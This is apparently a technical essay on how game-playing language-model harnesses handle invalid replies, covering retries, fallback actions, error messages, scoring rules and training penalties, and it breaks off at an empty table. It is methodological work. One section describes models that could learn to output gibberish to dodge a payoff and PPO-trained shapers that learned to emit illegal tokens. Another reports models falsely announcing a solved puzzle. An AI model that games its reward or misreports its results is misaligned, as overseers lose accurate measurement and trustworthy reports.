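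Chattopadhayay and Halder log the fallback rate so that retries can't improve one agent's results relative to another's unnoticed. Their published results come from a reduced run using GPT-4o, with 40 games per agent in the main comparisons. In one game, the agent must open whichever of two doors doesn't hide a tiger, and it can first listen for a hint that is right 85% of the time. Listening is also the default action, so fallbacks could have made a model that formatted its replies poorly look cautious. That didn't happen here. The agent with the engine listened an average of 1.45 times per game and opened one door. Those actions account for all of its 2.45 model calls per game, so none were resamples.

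The second game, a simulated attack on a small computer network, probably did involve retries. Over a horizon of 30 steps, the agent with the engine averaged 32.7 calls, an agent that received only the latest observation averaged 30.8, and one that kept its beliefs in prose averaged 30.0. If every game ran for 30 steps and every extra call was a resample, the parser rejected the first reply on about 9%, 3% and 0% of steps, respectively. The tables list calls but not fallbacks, so the engine's fallback rate could be anywhere from 0% to 9%. The three agents used the same model and parser, which suggests that the contents of a prompt can change the validity rate even when the required format stays the same.

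### Retrying without a fallback

In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) re-prompted the model when they couldn't parse its reply. They rejected automatic fallback actions, arguing that these would obscure what the model can do and contaminate the analysis. That is a good reason to keep the harness's actions separate from the model's, but re-prompting also changes the distribution of actions, as the 39% shows, and can leave a game unfinished.

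They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on maze games, with the models' built-in reasoning mode on and off.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs won | 7.8% | 43.3% |
| Runs that reached a win, a loss or a timeout | 98.6% | 59.7% |
| Average time per step | 0.5 seconds | 85.8 seconds |

With reasoning on, 40% of runs never reached any ending. Jiwatode and colleagues report that unparseable replies often came from models stuck in repetitive reasoning loops, which are common in small models. Such loops probably explain at least some of the unfinished runs. Retries are least likely to fix this kind of failure, since a model that loops on one maze layout may well loop again on the same layout.

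Without fallbacks, failures appear in the data as missing games instead of substituted actions. The 43.3% win rate counts unfinished runs as not won. Among finished runs, models with reasoning on won about 73%. That figure could be too high if the unfinished mazes were harder, so a report should include the completion rate with either win rate.

### What an error message changes

When the harness adds an error message e after a failed reply t₁, it samples the second reply from p(t | x(s), t₁, e) instead of p(t | x(s)). The bias from resampling may then shrink, disappear or grow.

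In the berry example, M's first replies include 20% that are failed harvests and 2.5% that are failed stays. Three different messages could have these effects:

- The harness keeps the failed reply in context and asks M to restate the same choice as "Action:" and a number. If M always does so, it harvests on 50% of turns, exactly as its replies intended.
- The harness deletes the failed reply and repeats the format instruction. If M chooses afresh and formats its answer correctly, it harvests on 41% of turns.
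- The message gives "Action: 0" as an example, and M copies it. M then harvests on 30% of turns and stays on 70%.

For malformed replies, the first message is the best of the three, provided that M restates its choice instead of making a new one. The experimenter can check this by comparing M's replies before and after the message on a sample of turns. A format example should contain a placeholder instead of a real action.

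After an illegal action, the message has to give M some information about the state, even if only that harvesting is impossible here. It may also list the legal actions. In Concordia, DeepMind's library for simulations with language-model agents, such messages are part of the simulated world. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that a generative model called the game master acts as the environment, checks each action that an agent proposes in prose, and tells the agent if the action is invalid. All the agents communicate in natural language, so they can all use this information.

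In the berry game, only M can read an error message, which may give it an advantage over T. Suppose neither agent can see whether a cell has berries, and half the cells do. When T tries to harvest a bare cell, it loses its turn. When M does the same, it gets an error message and another attempt, so it can move on the same turn. M therefore loses nothing by trying to harvest, and half the time it gets to move when T would have lost its turn. Making an illegal action use up M's turn removes this advantage.

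Retries also give M extra computation. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, three attempts allow 3,000 tokens, and if the failed replies stay in context, M can build on its earlier reasoning. T gets only one pass through its network. A language model that always formatted its replies correctly would also get one attempt, so it would have fewer tokens for reasoning than a model that made formatting errors. This could affect scores substantially, since a little reasoning doubled one model's score in Qi's tests. One remedy is to limit the tokens per turn instead of per reply.

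### Messages that bring back an old action

The bomb-defusal benchmark GPTNT delays any retry until the model's next turn. The harness then sends the error message with new screenshots of the bomb, so that the model acts on the current state.

Parekh and colleagues found that when an error message included an instruction to produce a valid action, or even just a suggestion to check the output, models treated it as a request to retry. They repeated the action from the failed turn instead of responding to the new state. The researchers report that describing the error in the past tense consistently avoided this, but they give no counts. Their sample message explains that the model's response caused it to skip its previous turn, but also includes an instruction to include an action. The past tense alone may therefore not explain the improvement, and making clear that the earlier turn is over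 could matter more.

The same problem could arise in the berry game. Suppose M's harvest reply is malformed, the harness submits "stay", and T takes the last berry. The harness then tells M to produce a valid action, and M repeats its harvest, which is now illegal. An experimenter reading the log could conclude that M failed to notice the empty cell, but the wording of the message may have caused the mistake.

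Messages after valid actions can also mislead a model. Parekh and colleagues tried function calling early on, but the providers' interfaces require a return message after every call. The software they used supplied the message "Final response processed", which models consistently took as confirmation that their action had worked. After a wrong move that earned a strike, a model often reported a green light that wasn't there and concluded it had solved the puzzle. The two players then spent several turns congratulating each other while the timer ran down. Parekh and colleagues switched to plain text replies, which need no return message.

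### Who waits during a retry

In a turn-taking game, the state does not change while an agent retries, however many attempts it makes. In PettingZoo's parallel interface, all agents submit their actions together and the environment waits for the slowest. In both cases, retries take computing time but no game time. A human player still has to wait, and the 86 seconds per step that Jiwatode and colleagues measured with reasoning enabled would be hard to tolerate.

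In real-time play, as in GPTNT's default mode, the delay uses up game time. The player who sees the bomb and the player who has the manual run in separate loops, so if one takes ten seconds to reply, the other may complete three or four turns. Parekh and colleagues found that 4,000 tokens took about a minute. At that speed, a reply that hits the 1,000-token limit takes about 15 seconds, or 5% of a five-minute mission. An immediate retry from the same prompt could take another 15 seconds, and the resulting action would be based on a half-minute-old view of the bomb.

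GPTNT also has a mode that pauses the game while the models write and advances the timer by about three seconds after each turn by the player who sees the bomb. An invalid reply from that player uses up one of roughly 100 turns in a five-minute mission. An invalid reply from the player with the manual takes no game time, but the partner gets no instructions that round. Retries would not advance the timer in this mode, but Parekh and colleagues still don't allow them because they want the same policy in every condition. Otherwise, differences between the two modes could come from the retry policy.

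Pausing had a large effect on the results. On bombs with a single puzzle, the average success rate across five models was 9.5% in real time and 24.4% with pauses. On bombs with several puzzles, mistakes caused 10% of GPT-5.2's failures in real time and 67% with pauses, and timeouts caused the rest. These differences reflect all the time the models spent writing, so they don't isolate the effect of retries, but they suggest that a retry policy that adds several seconds to many turns could noticeably change a model's score.

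A retry hurts both players in a cooperative game, because they share the timer, but helps the opponent in a competitive game. Suppose the berry game runs in real time, T acts once per second, and M takes five seconds per reply. With the validity rates from the earlier example and up to three attempts, M needs an average of 1 + 0.225 + 0.051 = 1.28 replies per turn, so its turns take 6.4 seconds instead of 5. T gets 28% more actions for each of M's turns, and berries may disappear while M is correcting its format.

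Asking for several actions in one reply reduces the number of replies that can fail. Jiwatode and colleagues found that asking for ten moves at a time, rather than one, cut the average time per step from 53 to 30 seconds and raised the win rate from 17.8% to 31.0%. But nothing else moved in their mazes, and they warn that moving enemies or blocked routes could invalidate a fixed plan. In the berry game, for example, T could empty the patch while M was still walking towards it.

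A fixed deadline per turn is probably the simplest rule for a mixed real-time game. The language model can use the time for one long reply or several short attempts, and a human or a trained policy gets the same number of seconds. The deadline stops the model's formatting errors from taking time away from the other players, though it doesn't equalise computation.

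## Scoring an invalid action

If the retries run out without a valid action from M, the game usually can't continue until the harness supplies one, and the experimenter must separately decide what to record in the results. For example, a harness can keep M in place for a turn and record the turn as invalid, or it can move M at random and record the move as M's own.

### The options and their assumptions

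| Rule | Effect in the berry game | Implied assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-op | M stays where it is | Doing nothing is neutral |
| First listed action | M stays, because "stay" is action 0 | The order of the list doesn't matter |
| Random legal action | M stays, moves or harvests by chance | An average legal action is a fair stand-in for the missing one |
| Designated safe action | M takes whichever action the experimenter considers harmless | An action that is harmless in the game is also neutral in the measurement |
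| Penalty | M loses points, usually on top of a no-op | Valid output is part of the task, and the experimenter knows what a failure should cost |
| Loss of the game | T wins | A player that can't produce an action can't play |
| Exclusion of the turn or episode | The turn, or the whole game, drops out of the results | Failures have nothing to do with what M would have chosen |
| Null action | The harness records a seventh action, "invalid", with its own payoff | There is a sensible payoff for it |

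Replacing an invalid action with a no-op is rarely neutral, because staying still leaves more berries for T and can look like restraint. Replacing it with the first listed action is the most arbitrary rule, because reordering the list changes M's score even though M is the same. If the list began with "up", a run of invalid actions would push M against the top wall.

A turn excluded from the results is still part of the game, because T has moved and the harness has usually submitted something for M. Excluding the whole episode solves that problem but can waste a lot of data. If 10% of M's turns are invalid and a game has 20 turns, about 88% of games contain at least one invalid turn, and the experimenter would discard them all.

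### One prisoner's dilemma, several scores

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose M cooperates on every valid turn, 10% of its turns are invalid, and its partner always cooperates. The valid turns contribute 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to M's mean payoff. The rest depends on the rule for invalid turns.

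| Treatment of M's invalid turns | M's mean payoff | Partner's mean payoff | M's recorded cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Defect | 3.2 | 2.7 | 90% |
| Random action | 3.1 | 2.85 | 95% |
| Zero points for both players | 2.7 | 2.7 | 90% |
| −1 for M, zero for its partner | 2.6 | 2.7 | 90% |
| Exclusion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

M's replies are the same in every row. When the fallback is "defect", M's mean payoff is 3 + 2q, where q is the share of invalid turns, so M scores higher the more often it fails. A model that failed half the time would average 4.0, compared with 3.0 for a model that formatted every reply correctly.

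Excluding invalid actions gives a score of 3.0 for any value of q below 100%, so a model that fails on 90% of its turns gets the same score as one that never fails. The validity rate therefore has to appear beside the score.

Making M forfeit is much harsher. If a game lasts ten turns and M loses all its points for one invalid turn, M keeps its 30 points in only 35% of games and averages about 1.05 points per turn.

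### How one fallback spreads

The partner in that example never reacts. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates on the first turn and then copies M's previous action. Suppose the fallback is "defect" and M's reply on turn 5 is unreadable.

| Turn | M's reply | Action submitted for M | Partner's action | M's points | Partner's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
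| 5 | unreadable | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperate | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The partner's record contains a defection on turn 6, although the partner never defects first and M never chose to defect. If M's actions fail on 10% of turns in a long game, both players defect 10% of the time in the log and each average 2.89 points. M no longer gains from the "defect" fallback, and an experimenter who reads only the actions would conclude that the players occasionally exploit each other.

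If M also plays tit-for-tat on its valid turns, the damage lasts. On the turn after the first fallback, M copies its partner's cooperation while its partner copies M's defection. They then swap roles every turn, averaging 2.5 points each. If another fallback defection then replaces one of M's cooperative moves, both players defect from that turn until the end of the game. With a 10% failure rate, this happens around turn 29 on average.

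A "cooperate" fallback would prevent this particular spiral, but it would also conceal a defection that M had intended and worded badly.

### A null action with its own payoff

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, treated invalid outputs as a null action, separate from the two real actions. They used reinforcement learning to train pairs of small language models on repeated two-action games. One model in each pair, the shaper, learned to influence how its opponent learned. Each reply was a single token. In the prisoner's dilemma, "C" meant cooperate, "D" meant defect, and every other token meant the null action, which they define as a failure to give a reasonable answer, not a refusal to play.

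Adding an action to the game means adding a row and a column to its payoff matrix. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma pays 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. This is the matrix from one player's side:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent's output is invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | discarded |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | discarded |
| **Invalid output** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

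The penalty is always one point below the lowest payoff in the game, so it is −1 here and −6 in the game of chicken, where a collision gives each player −5. When a player acts legally against an invalid opponent, Garcia Segura and colleagues discard the turn, so that player learns nothing from it. They also remove the turn from both players' histories, so neither can react to it. A tit-for-tat partner would respond to the last valid turn instead.

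The final scores also exclude null turns. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points per turn in the prisoner's dilemma and its opponent averaged 0.10. Null actions made up 2% of all actions. Scoring 2% of the shaper's turns at −1 would lower its average only to about 3.86, so excluding null turns can't explain its high average.

Garcia Segura and colleagues chose not to mask illegal tokens, partly because masking can change a model's probabilities in unexpected ways. This worry seems overstated for their games because every action is a single token, so that distortion doesn't arise. The better argument for a null action is that it lets researchers count the failures.

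Deleting a turn from the history works in a repeated matrix game because only the history carries over from one round to the next. The berry game also carries over positions and a berry count. If T harvests a berry on a turn when M's reply is invalid, the harness can leave that turn out of M's next prompt, but the berry is still gone.

### A fallback in a study of risk

Poker has no neutral action either. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em and measured their risk-taking in two ways. Participation is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts chips in the pot before the first shared cards appear, and Proactiveness is the share in which it raises at that stage. When each model played copies of itself, Participation ranged from roughly 18% for the most cautious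 model to about 45% for GPT-5.4.

If a reply is malformed, meaning it is empty, lacks an action, uses an unknown label or gives an invalid amount, the harness prompts the model again. It stops with an error after 60 failed attempts. If the reply names an action that isn't legal at that moment, the harness submits a call if calling is legal and a fold otherwise.

Using a call as the fallback could inflate measured risk-taking, since calling before the shared cards usually counts as Participation, but the effect depends on the action being replaced. A fold is illegal when there is no bet to call, and the harness turns it into a check, which adds no chips to the pot. An illegal raise becomes a call, so the model still counts as having entered the hand. This is closer to the original action than a fold would be, but the raise is not counted in Proactiveness, so the model appears less aggressive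 than its replies were.

Suppose a model asks for an illegal raise in 5 of 100 hands and enters 20 others normally. Its Participation is 25% if the illegal raises are converted to calls and 20% if they are converted to folds. This 5-point difference is about as large as the spread among the three most cautious models in the study, which ranged from 18% to 23%, but it is far too small to explain GPT-5.4's 45%. Illegal requests were probably rare, because every prompt listed the legal actions.

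The retries could matter more, because a raise needs a valid amount, while a call or fold only needs a zero, so a raise can fail in more ways. In an invented example, 20% of a model's replies are raises, 20% are calls and 60% are folds. If 80% of the raises and 95% of the other replies are valid, and each retry is a fresh sample, the harness records raises in 17.4% of hands. Both risk measures fall, and they fall most for the models that have the most trouble with amounts.

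With sixty attempts per turn, a model with only a 5% chance of a valid reply on each attempt would still produce an action on 95% of turns. In one logged hand, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held a three and a five, which are very weak cards, and needed 55 retries to produce a valid fold. In the action record, this looks like an ordinary cautious decision. Rong and colleagues saved every attempt and every originally requested action, so other researchers can recalculate both measures from first replies or with a different fallback.

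### Chess: forfeits and random moves

Chess is harder to score because a player can't pass, the legal moves change every turn, and one bad move can lose the game.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets models request the board or a list of legal moves before moving. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), models play each other, usually with the legal moves in the prompt. Kaggle's Game Arena supplies the position and the game's history but no list of legal moves. According to *Game Arena* (2026), each pair of models plays 40 games, and the harness responds to an illegal move only with a notice that it is invalid and a request for another. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) supplies the list and allows many failures in a row. MOSAIC's chess component is built on the LLM Chess software, but MOSAIC's *Chess LLM Worker* page describes a different ending from that of LLM Chess.

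| Platform | List of legal moves | Limit on failures | After the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Chess | on request | 3 attempts per conversation turn, 10 turns per move | loss |
| ChessArena | usually supplied | 5 retries | loss |
| *Game Arena* | not supplied | a preset number of retries | loss |
| *SPIN-Bench* | supplied | 10 illegal moves in a row | loss |
| MOSAIC | on request | 3 retries by default | random legal move |

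The limit has a huge effect on how often a model forfeits. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, and a model forfeits after k failures in a row, the chance that it forfeits a game in which it has to make n moves is 1 − (1 − p^k)^n. For 40 moves:

| Attempts allowed per move | 5% of attempts fail | 20% fail | 50% fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
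| 3 | 0.5% | 27% | 99.5% |
| 6 | almost 0% | 0.3% | 47% |
| 10 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 4% |

A model that produces an invalid action on a fifth of its attempts loses practically every game under the first rule and practically none under the last. *SPIN-Bench* reports that almost no model lost by making ten illegal moves in a row. Models could still have made single illegal moves often, so it reports illegal moves per turn separately.

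Real failures also cluster. In ChessArena, a player that picks legal moves at random ranked above several language models, and Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to forfeits. One of those models, Qwen3-8B, chose a legal move 96.2% of the time in a separate test that supplied a list of the legal moves. If its failures were independent, it would almost never fail six times in a row. Either certain positions or long games caused repeated failures, or the model lost many games through bad moves.

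### How forfeits shape the LLM Chess results

Kolasani and colleagues first tested models against a player that moves at random. These are the average results for 44 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 30 games per model. The last two rows are calculated from the others, counting a draw as half a point.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss through an instruction-following error | 24.4% | 71.9% |
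| Loss by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Win | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Score with forfeits as losses | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Score without forfeited games | 80.0% | 46.3% |

Forfeits account for every loss by the reasoning models and nearly every loss by the other models. Excluding forfeited games raises the other models' score from 13.0% to 46.3%, so the lower figure mostly measures whether a model could finish a game without breaking the protocol. The higher figure is not evidence of good chess, since most of the remaining games were draws against an opponent with no strategy.

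When the opponent plays at random, Kolasani and colleagues exclude games affected by technical faults such as timeouts, because they want to study the model's behavior. They keep such games when the opponent is a chess engine, because a timeout would matter in real use. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the two sets of results harder to compare.

A model that never produced a valid move would lose every game in LLM Chess. With MOSAIC's random-move fallback, it would play at random and score about 50% against LLM Chess's random opponent, well above the 13.0% average for models without special training in reasoning. MOSAIC's sample reply has a field for success but none that identifies a fallback, so the experimenter would need to add that field.

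Random moves can beat a weak model's choices. In ChessArena's test of single moves, the random player chose one of the engine's three best moves 14.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, without a list of legal moves, did so 12.9% of the time and made an illegal move in 35.5% of positions. Assuming random moves do as well in those positions as in the others, replacing the illegal moves with random legal ones would raise its rate to about 18%, close to the 18.5% it achieved with the list.

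The label "illegal" also means different things in different chess studies. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a reply as illegal if the move breaks the rules or if the software can't read it. The software couldn't read 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers, compared with less than 1% for each of the other models, so Claude Opus's illegal-move rate would overstate how often it breaks the rules relative to the others. The software also rejects ambiguous notation, while the harness in *Game Arena* repairs some of it, so the same answer could count as illegal in one study and legal in the other.

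### Supplying the legal moves

Giving a model a list of legal moves reduces the number of invalid actions that need a scoring rule. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 chess positions with and without such a list.

| Model | Legal moves, with list | Legal moves, without | Top-three moves, with list | Top-three moves, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
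| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.1% | 64.5% | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

Qwen3-8B made illegal moves almost constantly until it was given the list of legal moves, and even then it chose no better than the random player. The list mainly prevented errors for GPT-4.1 and o3, which found a top move slightly more often without it.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a model's move improves its chance of winning compared with the average legal move. They gave an illegal move a winning chance of zero, so it scores −100%. DeepSeek-V3 scored +10.7% with the list and −27.7% without it. The whole drop came from the score assigned to illegal moves rather than from weaker legal moves, since the average for legal moves alone is about +12% in both cases.

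The results from LLM Chess are less clear. Without access to the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. With only 30 games per setting, the rise could be chance. It could also be due to the protocol, because a model with fewer commands has fewer ways to make an error. When the harness put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and made moving the only command, o4-mini scored 96.7%.

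*ChessBench* (2026) reports a more dramatic increase, with Claude Opus's legal-move rate rising from 8% to 73% when it was given the legal moves. The short document names Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, as its author and credits the website chessbench.ai for its data. It gives no prompt, number of positions or model version for this result, so the figure is not reliable evidence, although Qwen3-8B's results make an effect of that size plausible.

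The document's interpretation is weaker still, because it presents the rise as proof that language models fail to keep track of the board while conceding that the difficulty may lie in working out which moves are legal. If 27% of moves were still illegal when the model only had to copy one from a list, some of the failures probably came from formatting rather than chess.

### What a penalty teaches

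During an evaluation, a penalty for an invalid action changes only the score, but in reinforcement learning it changes the model, because training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

If the penalty for an invalid action is too small, a model can learn to fail on purpose. In chicken, each player loses 5 points in a collision. If an invalid output scored zero, a model would score higher by producing gibberish than by colliding. Scoring invalid outputs below the game's lowest payoff, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did, removes that incentive.

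A penalty that is too large can favor safe formatting over good play. Suppose M can reply in two ways. A bare action is valid 99% of the time and earns 0.5 points on average when valid. A reply with reasoning leads to better moves, worth 0.8 points, but is valid only 90% of the time. With a penalty of λ points for an invalid output, the average rewards are

bare action: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01λ

reasoning first: 0.90 × 0.8 − 0.10λ

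| Penalty λ | Bare action | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.395 | −0.28 |

Above 2.5 points, training pushes M towards the bare action and worse moves. Its validity rate improves, so the training may appear to be working. Ideally, M would both reason and format its answer correctly, and it may get there if it learns the format quickly enough. The danger is greatest early in training, when long replies still fail often.

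Penalties for illegal actions can also make a model avoid actions that are probably legal. Suppose M can't see whether its cell has berries and assigns probability p to their being there. Harvesting earns 1 point if there are berries and loses λ points if there are none, while moving on earns nothing. Harvesting is worthwhile only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, M should harvest when p is above 50%. With a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%, so M would leave a cell to which it gives an 80% chance of having berries. Someone testing for restraint could mistake this avoidance of penalties for concern about the patch.

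A well-chosen penalty can still fail to prevent invalid actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues made the null action worse than any other outcome, but some shapers still learned to produce many illegal tokens. The training method, PPO, teaches a model to choose actions and predict its future rewards at the same time. At first, the shapers' prediction errors outweighed everything else in the training signal, and some shapers learned to produce illegal tokens because this made their rewards easier to predict. The researchers fixed this by giving prediction errors less weight, without changing the penalty.

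A model can also learn to make legal moves without learning to play well. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested a chess model on 100 positions at several stages of training. Legal moves rose from 38% at the first stage to 61% at the last, but the model matched the engine's best move in only 9% to 10% of positions throughout. The share of its legal moves that matched the engine therefore fell from 24% to about 16%. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the additional legal moves were good.

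In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues gave separate rewards for following the format, making a legal move and choosing one of the engine's top three moves. This gives a model partial credit for a readable but illegal move, and still rewards improvement once its moves are legal. With the list of legal moves supplied, their version of Qwen3-8B chose a top move in 23.4% of positions before this stage of training and 40.2% after it. Its rate of legal moves fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, so an experimenter who tracked only validity would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

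## Formatting failures that look like poor decisions

Suppose M finishes the berry game with a low score, and an experimenter concludes that M makes poor decisions. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The actions that the environment executed were the ones M chose.
2. M could express its choices in the required format.
3. M had enough tokens to finish its replies.
4. The rule for invalid outputs did not drive the score.

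Any of these can be false while M's judgment is sound, and the experimenter can check each of them.

### Checking the premises

The experimenter checks whether M chose the executed actions by comparing M's saved replies with what the harness submitted. The moves that lowered the score most are a good place to start, because a few bad moves can cause most of the loss. If M walked away from a full patch on turn 12, the reply for that turn shows whether M wrote "left", the parser took "left" from "three berries left", or the harness moved M at random. Checking only the worst moves can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs.

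Formatting is easiest to test when the harness tells M which action to take and M only has to write it in the required form. If M fails this copying task 15% of the time, formatting alone could make a similar share of its outputs in the game invalid. A perfect result is less conclusive, because the format may be harder to follow when M also has to think. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same accuracy on hard competition maths problems when they could reason freely (89.3% and 88.7%), but their results diverged sharply under format constraints. A free-text test therefore can't predict how well a model will do in a strict format.

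Experimenters can check the token limit mostly through logging. Providers usually report whether a reply ended by itself or hit the limit, and experimenters can rerun some of the cut-off turns with a higher limit. They should count empty replies separately. *When Agents Go Quiet* (2026) describes agents that returned nothing when their task called for a large, heavily formatted document. No error appeared, and in one session five empty replies in a row used about 50,000 tokens.

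To check whether the rule for invalid outputs caused a low score, the experimenter can recalculate the score twice, once giving every invalid turn the best possible payoff and once the worst. If the model scores poorly both times, the rule isn't responsible. If the two scores are far apart, the experimenter needs to know how much of the original score came from the model and how much from the fallback.

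### Splitting the score

Write v for the validity rate, G for the average score on valid turns and F for the average score that the fallback earns on the rest. If the harness allows no retries, the overall score is

S = v × G + (1 − v) × F.

This is exact for a set of separate decisions, because each one is either valid or invalid. Suppose a good action earns 1 point, any other action earns 0, and the fallback is good 20% of the time. One model gives valid replies on 98% of turns and chooses a good action on 70% of those, while another gives valid replies on 70% of turns and chooses a good action on 90% of those.

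0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.69

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69

The two scores are equal, but better formatting would hardly help the first model and could help the second a great deal.

The same formula can divide the gap between two models' scores into a part due to validity and a part due to choices, provided that F is the same for both. The validity part is the difference in v multiplied by (average G − F), and the choice part is the difference in G multiplied by average v. Suppose one model has v = 0.95 and G = 0.80, the other has v = 0.75 and G = 0.76, and F is again 0.20. Their scores are 0.77 and 0.62. Validity accounts for 0.20 × (0.78 − 0.20) = 0.116 of the gap, and choices account for 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034. An experimenter who saw only the scores would report a 15-point difference in skill, although the quality of valid choices accounts for less than 4 of those points.

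G isn't quite a measure of judgment either, because the invalid turns may have been the hard ones. But the experimenter can set limits on the true rate of good choices. The second model in the first example chose well on 63 of 100 turns and gave no valid reply on 30, so its true rate is between 63% and 93%. Reading the failed replies narrows this range. If 20 of the 30 state a clear choice and 18 of those choices are good, the range becomes 81% to 91%.

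### Errors over a long episode

In an episode of many turns, the formula is still arithmetically correct if the score is the sum of the points from each turn. But it no longer predicts the effect of better formatting, because a fallback can also lower G by affecting later valid turns. If a fallback makes M miss the last berry in a patch, M may spend the next four turns walking to another patch, and all four count as valid turns with no reward.

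Small failure rates also accumulate. If a model gives a valid reply on 98% of turns and its failures are independent, the chance of getting through 50 turns without an error is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| Validity rate per turn | 10 turns without an error | 50 turns | 200 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |

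If failures cluster, more episodes are free of errors, but the others contain several.

How much a formatting error lowers the success rate depends on the game. Suppose M has to walk 50 steps through a maze, always picks the right direction, gives a valid reply 98% of the time, and stands still whenever a reply is invalid. With a limit of 50 turns, M reaches the exit in 36% of episodes. One spare turn raises this to 73%, two raise it to 91%, and five raise it above 99%. Since M never picks a wrong direction, a success rate of 36% would reflect the turn limit more than M's ability to navigate.

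The formula with v = 0.98, G = 1 and F = 0 gives 0.98 in all of these cases. This describes the average turn fairly well but is a very poor estimate of the success rate under the tightest limit. For long episodes, the experimenter has to rerun the game with fewer formatting failures and measure how the score changes.

### The same models in a different harness

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did something similar on a large scale. It moved seven existing agent benchmarks into a shared harness, in which models act through structured tool calls, and kept each benchmark's success criteria. It then compared the new scores with those from the original harnesses. The benchmarks included AgentBench, whose database task lost over half its episodes to format errors in the original tests, as well as τ-bench and τ²-bench, which simulate customer service.

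| Model and task | Original harness | Shared harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, AgentBench database | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-2-70B, AgentBench database | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, AgentBench web browsing | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, τ-bench Retail | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench Retail | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, τ²-bench Retail | 81.1% | 45.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on the database task when the harness changed but the tools and scoring rule stayed the same. After inspecting the records of its runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures. The original harness had required actions as text in a set format. Llama-2-70B gained even more, narrowing its gap with GPT-3.5-Turbo from 23.7 points to 7.8. Anyone who took the original scores as a measure of database skill would have greatly overestimated the difference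 between the two models.

On τ-bench Retail, the ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed. The researchers' inspection suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote short calls that the harness could execute directly, while GPT-4o wrote longer replies that delayed the call or didn't match the format. If so, structured tool calls replaced one formatting demand with another that suited a different model.

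GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B date from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and current models are much better at calling tools. But Zhu and colleagues still found parsing failures in newer models. When a language model labeled the failures by cause, parsing failures made up 37.8% of the labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Running out of steps made up 32.4% of the labels for GPT-5-mini. A failed run could receive several labels, so these percentages aren't shares of failed runs.

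The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the whole harness changed. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the same web-search question in both harnesses, with the same search tools and the live web. In the original harness, it stopped after 3 of its 20 steps and wrote "I do not know", the exact reply that the prompt prescribed for such cases. In the shared harness, it kept searching and found the right answer. The shared prompt contained a worked example of a search in several stages, a planning step and advice on retrying, any of which could have helped. The first answer was a valid output that looked like a poor decision to stop, and the original prompt may well have encouraged it. Zhu and colleagues rightly describe this analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

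### Longer instructions, more format errors

A narrower experiment changed only the instructions. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave six models 24 small tasks in a folder of twelve files, such as fixing a bug or returning a value as JSON. The light version of the prompt had two lines, one for the model's role and one for the task. The balanced version added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change. The strict version had six stages, criteria for success and instructions for checking the work. (Cho calls these three prompts "harnesses", a narrower use of the word than the one here.)

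| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
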